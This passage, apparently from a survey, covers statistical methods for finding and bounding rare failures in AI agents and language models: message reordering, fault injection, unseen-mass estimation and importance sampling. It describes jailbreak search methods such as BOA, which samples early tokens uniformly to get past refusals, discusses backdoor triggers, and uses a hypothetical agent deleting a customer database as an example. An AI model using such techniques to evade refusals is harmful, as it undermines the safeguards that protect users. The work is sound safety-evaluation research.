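*ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) tested whether delaying tool replies can change an agent's decision when the content of the replies stays the same. The agent received three pieces of evidence and chose one of three providers. In the version about cloud backups, swapping the order of one pair of replies raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol chose a particular provider from 0% to 93.3%. The share rose from 26.7% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 100% to 20% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and changed little for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

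Each percentage comes from 15 runs. Vashagh also selected the altered orders using GPT-5.6 Sol, so the percentages may exaggerate how sensitive that model is to a typical change of order. The choice of a backup provider is also not a harmful failure. But the experiment shows that a single change of order can alter a decision. In the version about shipping companies, one swap lowered Gemini's rate only from 100% to 93.3%, while two lowered it to 6.7%.

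Three replies have only six possible orders, so a tester can try them all. Vashagh used this as a defence, accepting a decision only if at least four of the six orders produced it. In the cloud version, Claude's decisions split three to three in all ten trials. Ten replies would have 3.6 million orders, so random scheduling becomes useful at that scale.

In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a controller that holds back subagents' results and releases them under set conditions. In one of their examples, a subagent reports that the tests pass, and then another subagent changes the code while cleaning up. The report no longer applies, but the main agent gets no notice of this. On 200 tasks, all nine agents did worse when results arrived during the work (26.0% average success) than when they arrived together at the end (29.7%).

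The controller does much of what a PCT scheduler would need to do. It releases a result after a maximum waiting time so the system doesn't get stuck, and a strict scheduler would have to account for these releases in its guarantee. However, the controller follows conditions written for each task instead of choosing the order at random, so it has no detection guarantee. It also doesn't fix the content of the results, which can differ from run to run.

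It is unclear how often order causes failures in practice. *Position* (2026) argues that many coordination failures between agents are really concurrency failures, and that evaluations reporting only overall success rates can't distinguish them from failures caused by a lack of ability. But Khan searched 600 published traces of multi-agent systems for one kind of concurrency fault, in which an agent acts on a shared value that another agent has since changed, and found none. Few of those traces came from systems where agents read and write shared data in the way the fault requires, so the result is weak evidence about systems where they do. It suggests, though, that the fault is irrelevant to many designs.

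### What the tester has to fix or record

The bound holds exactly only if nothing varies between runs except the order of messages. A model must always return the same output for the same input, and a tool must return the same reply whenever the agents' earlier actions were the same. Testers therefore have to reset files and databases before every run, replace live websites with copies and control the clock. Khan's proofs make the same assumption about models, and Khan acknowledges that deployed models don't satisfy it.

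Setting the temperature to 0 isn't always enough, so testers can record a run and play it back. Chawla and Koul's tool in *Chronicle* (2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision (a choice of which component acts next). It can then replay the whole run without calling the model, or rerun selected parts with new code. In tests on six recorded failures, 20 replays of each were identical, although the "models" in these tests were simple programs with fixed responses.

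Replay alone cannot search for new failures. If a message arrives earlier than in the recording, the agent's next model call has a new input, and the recording has no output for it. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) replaces the model with preset responses to make tests repeatable, and these have the same problem. A search over orders needs a live model with controlled randomness, and a recording is most useful afterwards to reproduce the failure. Chawla and Koul's tool also can't yet record parallel tool calls, and it misses reorderings that don't change the number of calls of each type.

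A tester can also let the model's randomness vary and account for it in the bound. Imagine that every run comes with a list of random numbers, drawn in advance, that settles all the model's samples and any randomness in the tools. Once the list is fixed, the message order determines the rest of the run. Let c be the share of lists for which a failure of depth d exists. PCT draws its priorities independently of the list, so its chance of finding a failure in one run is at least

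c/(w² × kᵈ⁻¹),

where w is the largest number of messages that can be waiting at once and k is the total number of messages. With c = 10%, the 15,000 runs for a depth-2 failure become 150,000. If the tester reuses one list for every run, the factor c disappears, but the guarantee covers only that list.

The bound now depends on c, which the tester doesn't know. Even at depth 1, a failure that needs an unusual order and then occurs only once in a million samples is still too rare to find in practice.

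### An illustration with disturbed steps

Many agent failures have causes other than message order, such as a tool error, a missing file or misleading text on a web page. Fault injection means introducing such problems deliberately. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) uses it for communication faults between agents, because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) provides adjustable sets of faults for testing agents that use tools.

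Could a tester place these faults at random and obtain a guarantee like PCT's? The following numbers are our own and don't describe a real agent. The agent takes 50 steps, and at each step the tester can introduce one of ten disturbances. A failure occurs if d particular steps each receive a particular disturbance and the other steps receive none. In each run, the tester picks d different steps at random and a random disturbance for each. The number of possible combinations is

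G = C(50, d) × 10ᵈ,

where C(50, d) is the number of ways to choose d steps out of 50. Each run has a 1/G chance of hitting the right combination.

| Disturbances needed (d) | Chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1 in 122,500 | 367,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 19.6 million | 58.7 million |

These figures apply if the agent always fails once it meets the right disturbances. If it fails in only a fraction c of those runs, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1/c. At c = 10%, finding a failure with d = 2 takes about 3.7 million runs.

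If an agent behaves the same way every time, working through all 122,500 combinations for d = 2 is better than choosing at random, because it is certain to find the failure and takes a third as many runs. This advantage almost disappears when c is 10%, because the tester must then repeat each combination 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, which takes about 3.6 million runs in total.

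### Covering every combination

The 367,000 runs have a 95% chance of trying any given combination, but they will probably miss some of the other 122,499. A developer may want to claim that the test has tried all of them. *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?* (Majumdar and Niksic, 2018) gives a general formula for this.

Suppose there are G combinations, and each run hits any given one with probability at least p. After N independent runs, the chance of having missed a given combination is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of having missed at least one of them is no more than the sum of these chances, G × (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this at or below δ, it is enough to have

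N ≥ (ln G + ln(1/δ))/p.

In the illustration with d = 2, G is 122,500 and p is 1/122,500. With δ = 5%, the formula gives (11.7 + 3.0) × 122,500, or about 1.8 million runs. This is roughly five times the number needed for a single combination, and the factor grows slowly with G because G appears only inside a logarithm.

Majumdar and Niksic wanted to explain why random testing works so well on distributed systems. Jepsen, a tool that cuts the network between randomly chosen groups of computers, has found subtle bugs in many widely used databases. Suppose a bug appears whenever two particular computers can't communicate, and each test assigns every computer to one of two groups by coin flip. Each test then has a 50% chance of separating any given pair, however many computers there are. With 100 computers there are 4,950 pairs, and 17 random tests have at least a 95% chance of separating every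 pair at least once.

A small number of tests is enough because each test covers thousands of pairs. Engineers use the same principle in t-way combinatorial testing, where they choose tests so that every combination of values of any t settings appears at least once. For the program with 20 on/off settings, there are 760 ways to choose two settings and their values. Each appears in a quarter of random configurations, and 34 random configurations have at least a 95% chance of covering them all.

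The agent test could be equally efficient if the tester disturbed all 50 steps in every run. Any particular pair of disturbances would then occur in one run out of 100, and about 1,500 runs would cover all 122,500 pairs, compared with 1.8 million runs with only two disturbances each. But this works only if the pair still causes the failure whatever happens at the other 48 steps. An agent that meets an error at step 3 may abandon the task before it reaches the steps where the pair occurs. In this example, instability therefore increases the number of runs needed more than a thousandfold.

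Covering a combination also doesn't rule out a failure. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) points out that one test of a combination may pass while another test of the same combination exposes a bug. A language model may even pass a test once and fail the identical test on the second attempt. Majumdar and Niksic guarantee only that the tests cover every combination, and they leave the test for failure to the programmer.

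### What could play the role of depth?

A structural parameter is useful only if it is small for real failures and each condition it counts comes from a limited list of options. PCT works because an ordering constraint can go wrong at only k places in a run.

The number of changed messages or disturbed steps fits this description best. In Vashagh's results, one or two changes of order were enough to alter some decisions. Khan gave an agent the same task twice, changing only one shared value, and the agent's decision about a ticket's priority changed in 150 of 200 cases. The decision usually changed when the two values called for different priorities, and usually stayed the same otherwise. Both experiments show that one condition can be enough to change a decision, but not that most harmful failures need only one or two, since the researchers chose situations where they expected the change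 to matter.

Conversation turns are easy to count, but each turn can contain almost any text. A failure that always takes three turns could still depend on the exact wording of all three. If the tester limits each turn to one of 20 prepared messages, there are 8,000 possible three-turn conversations, and running 24,000 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of trying any particular one. The guarantee then covers only failures that those messages can cause.

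Combined features of a prompt, such as its language, length and format, suit t-way testing better. With ten features and five possible values for each, 246 random prompts have at least a 95% chance of covering every pair of values. However, many prompts share each pair, and the model may fail on only a few of them. A guarantee would require a minimum failure probability across all prompts with the pair, and it would not cover a failure that depends on a feature missing from the list.

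A tester with access to the model's sampling could also change a few tokens near the start of a response. The small language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 250,000 ways to change one of the first five tokens and about 25 billion ways to change two. The instability that keeps PCT's proof from applying could help here, because a single early change can redirect the whole response. But the model might almost never generate the altered token in normal use, so a failure found this way could be extremely rare.

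There is also reason to doubt that any such number is small for most rare failures. Yang and colleagues say that rare events in language models typically depend on the meaning of the whole output. They offer this as a premise for their method, not as a measured result. Even if it is true, a failure that unfolds over a long output could still have a small number of causes.

The evidence that concurrency bugs are shallow comes from studies such as Lu and colleagues' examination of 105 real bugs. Researchers could study AI failures in a similar way by taking recorded incidents, removing one condition at a time and checking whether the failure still occurs. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs when its conditions are met, each check needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Like the studies of concurrency bugs, such a study would probably make failures look simpler than they are.

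## What can be guaranteed when no structural parameter is known?

Without a structural parameter, a tester can't rule out that a failure depends on every detail of a run. In the worst case, exactly one of the system's possible behaviours is a failure, and observing the others doesn't help to predict which one it is.

### The N/M limit

Suppose a system has M possible behaviours, exactly one of which is a failure, and each is equally likely to be the failure. If each run shows one behaviour, N runs find the failure with probability at most N/M.

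To prove this, suppose all the random choices in the search, including the model's own, are fixed in advance. Every run before the failure is found passes, which rules out one behaviour but doesn't show which of the others fails. The random choices therefore determine a list of at most N behaviours that the search tries in order until it finds the failure. The failure is equally likely to be any of the M behaviours, so the probability that it is on the list is at most N/M. This bound holds for every set of random choices, so it also holds on average.

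With a trillion possible behaviours, a million runs have at most a one in a million chance of finding a single failing one, and a 95% chance would take 950 billion runs. Using earlier results to choose the next input doesn't help, because a pass doesn't show which of the remaining behaviours fails. The 1/nᵏ limit on schedulers is the same result applied to one run and nᵏ possible schedules.

This limit applies to what a tester can guarantee, but most real failures are easier to find than it suggests. A failure usually covers many behaviours, and if one in 1,000 of the trillion behaviours fails, 2,995 random runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The result of one test can also help predict others, since a model that explains how to make one poison is more likely to explain how to make another. Burckhardt and colleagues likewise argue that concurrency bugs are easier to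 find in practice than in the worst case, because no adversary has placed them.

Backdoors are an exception. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model so that it appears only after a secret trigger. If the trigger is ten random lower-case letters, there are 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possibilities. A billion runs, each trying one of them, would have about a 0.0007% chance of finding the backdoor. A tester who wants to promise more than N/M has to make an assumption that excludes such cases.

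### When a parameter exists but its value is unknown

Testers who use PCT have made such an assumption, and Burckhardt and colleagues' tool copes with an unknown depth d by drawing it at random. They don't specify the distribution, but one workable choice is to set d to 1 in half of the runs, to 2 in a quarter, to 3 in an eighth and so on. These shares, 2⁻ᵈ, add up to 1, so a single search covers every depth. Its chance of finding a bug of depth d is at least

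2⁻ᵈ × 1/(n × kᵈ⁻¹)

per run, which is the usual guarantee divided by 2ᵈ. For the Dryad bug of depth 2, the guaranteed chance falls from one in 48,155 to one in 192,620, and the runs needed for a 95% chance of detection rise from 144,000 to 577,000. At depth 3 the loss is a factor of 8, which is small next to the factor of almost 10,000 that the third constraint itself costs.

Drawing the structural parameter d at random works because the theorem already gives a guarantee for each value of d, and that guarantee is useful when d is small. Random drawing doesn't help if nobody knows whether such a parameter exists. A tester could assign a number to any language model failure, such as how many tokens must take particular values to trigger it, but if that number is 50, the guarantee is worthless even if the tester knows it.

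PCT has the same weakness in theory. Burckhardt and colleagues acknowledge that d could be as large as the number of steps, which would make their bound worse than 1/nᵏ. They consider this impossible in practice, especially in modern software, which has many loosely connected components. The candidate parameters for AI systems, such as the number of disturbed steps, do not yet have comparable support.

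### Estimating how much behaviour is still unseen

A tester can also estimate the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next run will show a kind of behaviour that has not yet appeared. The tester sorts n runs into kinds of behaviour and counts the kinds that appeared exactly once, written f₁. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is f₁/n. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists now use it to estimate the share of animals that belong to undiscovered species.

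Leaving out one run at a time shows why the estimate works. A run's kind is missing from the other n − 1 runs only if it appeared exactly once, which is true for a share f₁/n of the runs. Independent runs are interchangeable, so on average this share equals the chance that the n-th run is of a kind not seen in the first n − 1. The chance of seeing a new kind can only fall as runs accumulate, so the estimate is, on average, slightly too high for the run after the n-th. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) shows that the average excess is at most 1/n.

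If 20 kinds of behaviour each appeared once in 10,000 runs, the estimated probability that the next run shows a new kind is 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

An upper confidence bound has to allow for two random errors. The unseen mass exceeds its own average by more than ε with a probability of at most e^(−ε²n), a result that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) takes from earlier work. The estimate f₁/n falls more than ε below its average with a probability of at most e^(−ε²n/2), because changing one run changes f₁ by at most 2. Allowing a 2.5% chance for each error gives, with 95% confidence,

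unseen mass ≤ f₁/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln 40 / n).

For the 10,000 runs, the bound is 0.2% + 4.6% = 4.8%, or 24 times the estimate. It is so loose partly because it has to hold for any distribution of behaviours. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For 10,000 runs, that is a root-mean-square error of about 0.8 percentage points, four times the estimate.

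Splitting the runs gives a much tighter bound. The tester lists the kinds of behaviour in the first 5,000 runs, then counts how many of the other 5,000 show a kind not on the list. Once the list is fixed, each later run independently has the same chance of showing an unlisted kind, so the exact bound for counting failures applies. If 20 of the later runs show an unlisted kind, the unseen mass is at most 0.58% with 95% confidence.

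A small unseen mass can still contain the failure that matters. If a model always gives the same response except for a harmful one once in a million runs, 10,000 runs will probably miss the harmful response, and the estimate of the unseen mass will be 0. Like any result with no observed failures, this can't distinguish a true value of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻⁹. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that no estimator of the unseen mass has a relative error that shrinks to 0 for every distribution as the number of runs grows.

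### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes and security holes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied Good–Turing estimation to fuzzing by treating each path through the program's code as a species. The residual risk is the chance that the next input triggers an error when none has appeared so far.

Böhme defines a kind of behaviour by both the path the program takes and whether it crashes. If no input so far has caused a crash, every kind that involves a crash is still unseen. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore can't exceed the unseen mass, which is the chance that it produces an unseen kind of behaviour.

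In one example, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was 7 × 10⁻⁶. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the estimate was 8 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, finding the next new path would take about 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes. The fuzzer ran for a week without causing a crash.

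If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a lower figure of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ for the risk of a crash after 24 hours. Counting paths is still useful because it shows whether the search is reaching new parts of the program. A record without crashes doesn't show whether the fuzzer explored widely or kept repeating the same few paths.

Neither figure is strictly valid for AFL, because it keeps the inputs that reached new paths and generates variations on them, so the chance of finding a particular error can rise during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this effect adaptive bias and introduces two classes of estimators to deal with it. Testers change their sampling distribution in the same way when they use a language model to write new attacks based on the ones that came closest to working.

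The estimate can also be far too high. A run usually covers many pieces of code. If the tester counts these pieces instead of whole paths, one unusual run can add hundreds that have appeared only once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the 100th run enters a rarely visited part of a program and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Their correction counts the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once, which gives 3/100, or 0.03. On eight real programs, the correction cut the median error to a fifth of the original. It would also suit AI agents, because one odd session can contain dozens of tool calls that appear nowhere else.

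The estimate of residual risk also depends on who is searching for failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies it only to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's.

### Which outputs count as the same behaviour?

A fuzzer can identify a path automatically, but a language model's responses have no natural division into kinds, so an estimate of the unseen mass is correct only for the definition of a kind that the tester chose. Suppose a tester collects 10,000 long responses. If only identical texts count as the same kind, nearly every response is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only kinds are "refused" and "complied", both will probably appear many times and the estimate is 0%. Sorting by topic and tone might leave 20 kinds that appeared once, for an estimate of 0.2%.

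The unseen mass bounds the failure probability only if all runs of the same kind get the same verdict from the failure test. The tester could then read one transcript of each kind, so 10,000 runs that fall into 300 kinds would take 300 readings. If none of these is a failure, the failure probability is at most the unseen mass. But a kind defined by topic, tone and length can include two answers about the same chemical, only one of which contains the step that makes the instructions work. Narrower kinds are less likely to mix failures with non-failures, but more of them will appear only once.

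*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to outputs that are compared by distance instead of sorted into fixed kinds. An output counts as new if no earlier output lies within a chosen distance, and the estimate is the share of runs whose output has no other output within that distance. Language models can convert text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other, so a tester could apply this method to responses. The tester would still have to choose the distance, and a command that deletes a test database may lie very close to one that deletes the real database.

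A judge model could sort the responses instead, but its mistakes would affect the count. If it creates a new label for one ordinary response in every 1,000, it adds ten false kinds to a test of 10,000 runs. In the example with 20 kinds, those ten could account for half of the estimated unseen mass. If the judge puts a new kind of harm under an existing label, the estimate will be too low.

### Searching the tree of possible responses

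Someone who can read a model's token probabilities can search for unlikely responses instead of waiting for them to appear. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree, with one branch for each token the model could write next, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that response. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri et al., 2025) uses this tree to define the jailbreak oracle problem, which is to determine, for a given model, prompt, sampling settings and judge, whether any response with probability at least a threshold τ is one the judge counts as a jailbreak.

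The probability threshold τ limits the search in much the same way as a structural parameter. The probabilities of all responses of a given length add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ responses of that length can reach the threshold. If τ is one in 10,000, there are at most 10,000 responses to check at each length, however large the vocabulary.

But any particular long response is extremely improbable, even a typical one, so a fixed threshold would exclude nearly all of them. Lin and colleagues therefore lower the threshold as responses get longer. For a response of n tokens, it is

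τ(n) = ε × L(n),

where L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled response and ε is a number the tester chooses. If L(n) halves with each token, it is about 10⁻³⁰ at 100 tokens. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the threshold is then about 10⁻³⁴, and up to 10³⁴ responses could reach it. The search is finite but far too large to complete by brute force.

Lin and colleagues' program, BOA, first samples ten ordinary responses in case the prompt is easy to break. If none is a jailbreak, it searches the tree as follows:

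1. Take the partial response with the highest score.
2. Extend it by each token that the sampling settings allow, and drop any extension whose probability falls below the threshold.
3. Generate about ten longer continuations of each extension, have a judge model rate how close each comes to a jailbreak, and use the average rating as the extension's score.
4. Stop if one of the continuations is a jailbreak. Otherwise return to step 1.

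The first 20 tokens of each continuation are sampled from the allowed tokens with equal probability. Refusals usually begin within the first few tokens, and ordinary sampling would nearly always produce them.

The researchers tested BOA on eight open-weight models with 128 harmful prompts, allowing ten minutes per prompt and setting ε to 10⁻⁴. They compared it with plain sampling that processed the same number of tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found jailbreaks for 24.2% of prompts, compared with 11.7% for plain sampling. The gains on other models were smaller. On the largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, BOA raised the rate from 4.7% to 7.8%, a difference of four prompts.

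The sampling settings had a much larger effect. By default, Llama 3.1 samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, which may be one or two tokens when a refusal is likely. When Lin and colleagues had it sample from a fixed number of tokens (5, 10 or 20) at every step, BOA found jailbreaks for more than 90% of prompts. A result for one setting is therefore weak evidence about another.

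### Why a negative answer is not proof of safety

Anyone can check a jailbreak that BOA finds by reading the response, but when BOA finds none, the search has usually run out of time. On the smaller Llama 3.1 model, it found jailbreaks for 31 of the 128 prompts, timed out on 89, and finished without finding one on the other eight. Lin and colleagues describe BOA as a tool for finding failures and say that a timeout is not a proof of safety.

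A completed search shows only that no single response with a probability above the threshold counts as a jailbreak according to the judge. It doesn't limit the total probability of all harmful responses. Suppose a million differently worded harmful responses each have a probability of 10⁻⁸. Together they make up 1% of the model's output for that prompt, but a search with a threshold of 10⁻⁷ would correctly report no jailbreaks above that threshold. Plain sampling would probably produce one of them within 300 samples.

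For the same reason, ε is not a failure rate. It compares the probability of one response with that of a typical response, which is itself so improbable that it may never occur twice. Lin and colleagues describe ε = 10⁻⁴ as corresponding to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but the elicitation probability for the prompt could be much higher or lower than 10⁻⁴.

The search also covers only one prompt and one turn of conversation, and it depends on the judge. To save time, BOA considers at most the 512 most probable tokens at each step, which could exclude a few permitted responses.

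### Choosing which prompts to sample again

Sampling thousands of prompts many times each takes a lot of compute. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) uses a small first round of tests to decide which prompts to test further.

They took 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and collected five responses to each from two small models. In a separate round, they collected 150 responses to every prompt. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both rounds (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the first round, 790 had at least one in the second.

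The researchers trained a set of decision trees on the first-round results to predict which prompts these would be. The inputs were an embedding of each prompt and simple features of its text, such as length and reading difficulty. They scored each prompt with a version of the predictor that was not trained on any prompt with the same intent. They then ranked the prompts that had not failed in the first round and checked how many second-round failures were near the top.

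| Result for the top-ranked 10% of prompts | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts selected | 493 | 561 |
| Hidden failures found | 201 of 790 (25.4%) | 40 of 214 (18.7%) |
| Gain over choosing prompts at random | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |

For Qwen, simply ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed gave a 2.40-fold gain, so most of the advantage comes from failures clustering among similar prompts. These failures therefore violate the N/M limit's assumption that results on one input give no information about the others.

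The baseline for the ranked method samples 150 responses for each prompt in a random tenth of the prompts. A tester could instead spread the same 73,950 responses evenly, giving each of Qwen's 4,923 prompts another 15. Among prompts that fail in 2% of responses, even spreading would find about 26% and the ranked method about 24%, assuming it ranks them as well as the average hidden failure. Ranking helps most with rarer failures. Among prompts that fail in 0.5% of responses, it would find about 13%, and even spreading about 7%.

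Some of the hidden failures may also be mistakes by the judge model. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and found that about a fifth of the responses the judge had labelled as failures were not failures. A prompt needs only one flagged response out of 150 to count as a hidden failure, so a single mistake by the judge can be enough.

The ranking has no worst-case guarantee. Of Qwen's 790 hidden failures, 589 ranked outside the top tenth, and a failure on a prompt unlike any that has failed before may always rank low. Broadwater and Broadwater say that a low score doesn't establish safety and that they have not found an optimal way to divide the budget.

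A tester can get a modest guarantee by using only half of the extra responses for the highest-ranked prompts and spreading the rest evenly. Each of Qwen's 4,923 prompts would then receive at least seven more responses. For any prompt that fails in at least 1% of responses, the chance of seeing a failure would be at least 6.8%, compared with 14% if the tester spread the whole budget evenly.

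## Can importance sampling measure failures too rare to observe?

Ranking prompts or searching a tree of responses can find failures faster than random testing, but the share of runs that fail in these searches does not estimate the failure probability p. Importance sampling estimates p by altering the system so that it fails often, then correcting the observed failure rate using each failing run's probability in the original system.

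### The estimator

The proposal distribution is the altered distribution from which the tester draws runs. Let P(y) be the probability of run y under the original system and Q(y) its probability under the proposal. The run's importance weight is w(y) = P(y)/Q(y). The failure probability is the total probability of all failing runs, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves it unchanged:

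p = Σ P(y) F(y) = Σ Q(y) × w(y) × F(y).

The last expression is the average of w(y)F(y) over runs from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw N such runs and estimate p as

p̂ = (1/N) × Σᵢ w(yᵢ) F(yᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the tester repeated the whole test many times, the average result would approach p. This requires only that the proposal can produce every failing run that the original system can.

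Suppose a model gives one particular harmful response with probability 10⁻⁶, and an altered copy gives it with probability 0.5. The weight of that response is 2 × 10⁻⁶. If it appears in 48 of 100 runs of the copy, the estimate is 0.48 × 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 9.6 × 10⁻⁷.

For a language model, the weight is a product of one probability ratio per token. For an agent, the product includes only the tokens the model writes, because replies from tools and users have the same probability under both systems, given the steps before them, and so cancel. The tester needs the token probabilities of both models, which usually limits the method to developers and people testing open-weight models.

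### What determines the number of runs

Let r be the share of proposal runs that fail. The weights of these failing runs average p/r. Let D be the dispersion of these weights, which is their variance divided by the square of their average. If all failing runs have the same weight, D is 0.

By this definition, the average squared weight of a failing run is (p/r)² × (1 + D). Only a share r of runs fail, so the average of (wF)² over all runs is p²(1 + D)/r. Subtracting p², the square of the average, gives the variance for one run, and dividing by N gives the variance of the estimate:

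Var(p̂) = (p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Yang and colleagues use this form because it separates two problems. The first term is large when failures are scarce even under the proposal, and the second is large when the weights are uneven.

If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, half of the runs drawn from the proposal fail, and the dispersion is 4, then the terms in brackets are 1 and 8. The standard error is therefore 3p/√N, so 900 runs give a relative error of 10%. With plain sampling, r = p and D = 0, so the bracket is about a million and the same accuracy takes 100 million runs.

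| Proposal | Share of runs that fail (r) | Dispersion (D) | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original system | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 100 million |
| Frequent failures, equal weights | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Frequent failures, uneven weights | 0.5 | 4 | 900 |
| Occasional failures, uneven weights | 0.01 | 4 | 49,900 |
| Frequent failures, very uneven weights | 0.5 | 10,000 | 2.0 million |

A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same relative proportions as the original system. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give p. But nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p.

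Long runs make the weights uneven because small differences in the tokens' ratios multiply. As a rough calculation, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently among failing runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical ratio is within about 5% of the average. If half of the runs fail, reducing the error to 10% takes about 160 runs for responses of 100 tokens and 2,300 for responses of 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily write in one session, it takes 14 trillion. A proposal for long sessions therefore has to match the original model almost everywhere and differ only at the few steps that affect whether the run fails.

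### When the proposal misses a way of failing

A hypothetical coding agent deletes a customer's database with a shell command in 2 × 10⁻⁷ of runs and through the cloud provider's control panel in 8 × 10⁻⁷, for a total failure rate of 10⁻⁶. Under the tester's proposal distribution, the agent deletes the database with the shell command in half of runs but through the control panel in only one run in 100 million. Runs that fail in the same way have the same importance weight.

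In 900 runs, the tester will see about 450 deletions by shell command, each with a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate will be about 2 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of only 3%, and nothing in the data indicates a problem.

The estimator is still unbiased, but that can mean little for a single test. About once in 111,000 repetitions of the test, a control-panel deletion will appear. Its weight is 80, so the estimate jumps to about 9%, nearly 90,000 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. Getting the true error down to 10% would take 6.4 billion runs, 64 times as many as plain sampling needs.

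Common measures of accuracy can also hide poor estimates. Yang and colleagues point out that an underestimate can never add more than 1 to the mean squared relative error, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81. For one extremely rare event in their experiments, the estimates were widely scattered and usually too low, yet the improvement over plain sampling by this measure was larger than for any other event. They therefore judge methods by how many factors of ten separate an estimate from the true value.

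The tester cannot use the observed weights to certify an upper bound on the risk. A second agent, identical except that it never uses the control panel to delete anything, would almost certainly produce the same results in the 900 proposal runs, yet the first agent's failure probability is five times as high. The probability of the missed failure could also be far larger than 8 × 10⁻⁷ without changing what the tester sees. Yang and colleagues likewise note that, in their method, the observed weights can look healthy even when the true dispersion is arbitrarily large.

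An upper bound on p requires separate knowledge of the weights. If we could prove that no failing run has a weight above W, the 95% bound on p after N clean proposal runs would be 3W/N, by the same calculation as for a test that differs from real use. With W = 0.001, 3,000 clean runs would give a bound of one in a million. But proving this limit would require showing that the proposal makes every possible failure at least 1,000 times as likely, including failures nobody has thought of.

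Drawing some of the runs from the original system guarantees a limit on the weights, but the limit is too high to reduce the number of runs needed. If half of the runs come from the original system, no weight can exceed 2. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million then takes 6 million runs without a failure, twice as many as plain testing.

A lower bound on p is much easier to get. The estimate is never negative and its average is at most p, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times p. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound on p, however poor the proposal, as long as the failure test is accurate and the tester chose the proposal before drawing the runs. In the database example, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that p is at least 10⁻⁸. Importance sampling can thus take far fewer runs than plain testing to show that a system is dangerous. The same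 argument gives no upper bound on p, so it can't show that a system is safe.

### Searching over random inputs

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined a failure as the model's top choice being one particular token. They drew inputs from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, with each token drawn independently. For each distribution and model, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and picked 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

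Both methods use gradients, which show how much a small change to each part of the input would raise the model's score for the target token. The first makes it more likely to sample tokens that raise the score, but it adjusts each input position separately. It can therefore miss failures that depend on a combination of tokens, such as when a model outputs the target only if the last two input tokens match. The second can find such combinations because it scores the whole input. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, and mostly visits high-scoring inputs.

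Each method could make up to 65,536 model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of 0, so Wu and Hilton compared the methods by accuracy instead of by the number of runs saved. Many of the methods' raw estimates were also 0, so Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's results before scoring them. Fitting this correction requires tokens with known probabilities, which a tester studying a new failure would not have.

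They acknowledge that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing input. If the search finds none, the estimate will probably be 0. Parulekar and Liu compared estimators, including a staged search, and found that their ranking depends on how one counts the computation they use.

### Steering a model away from refusing

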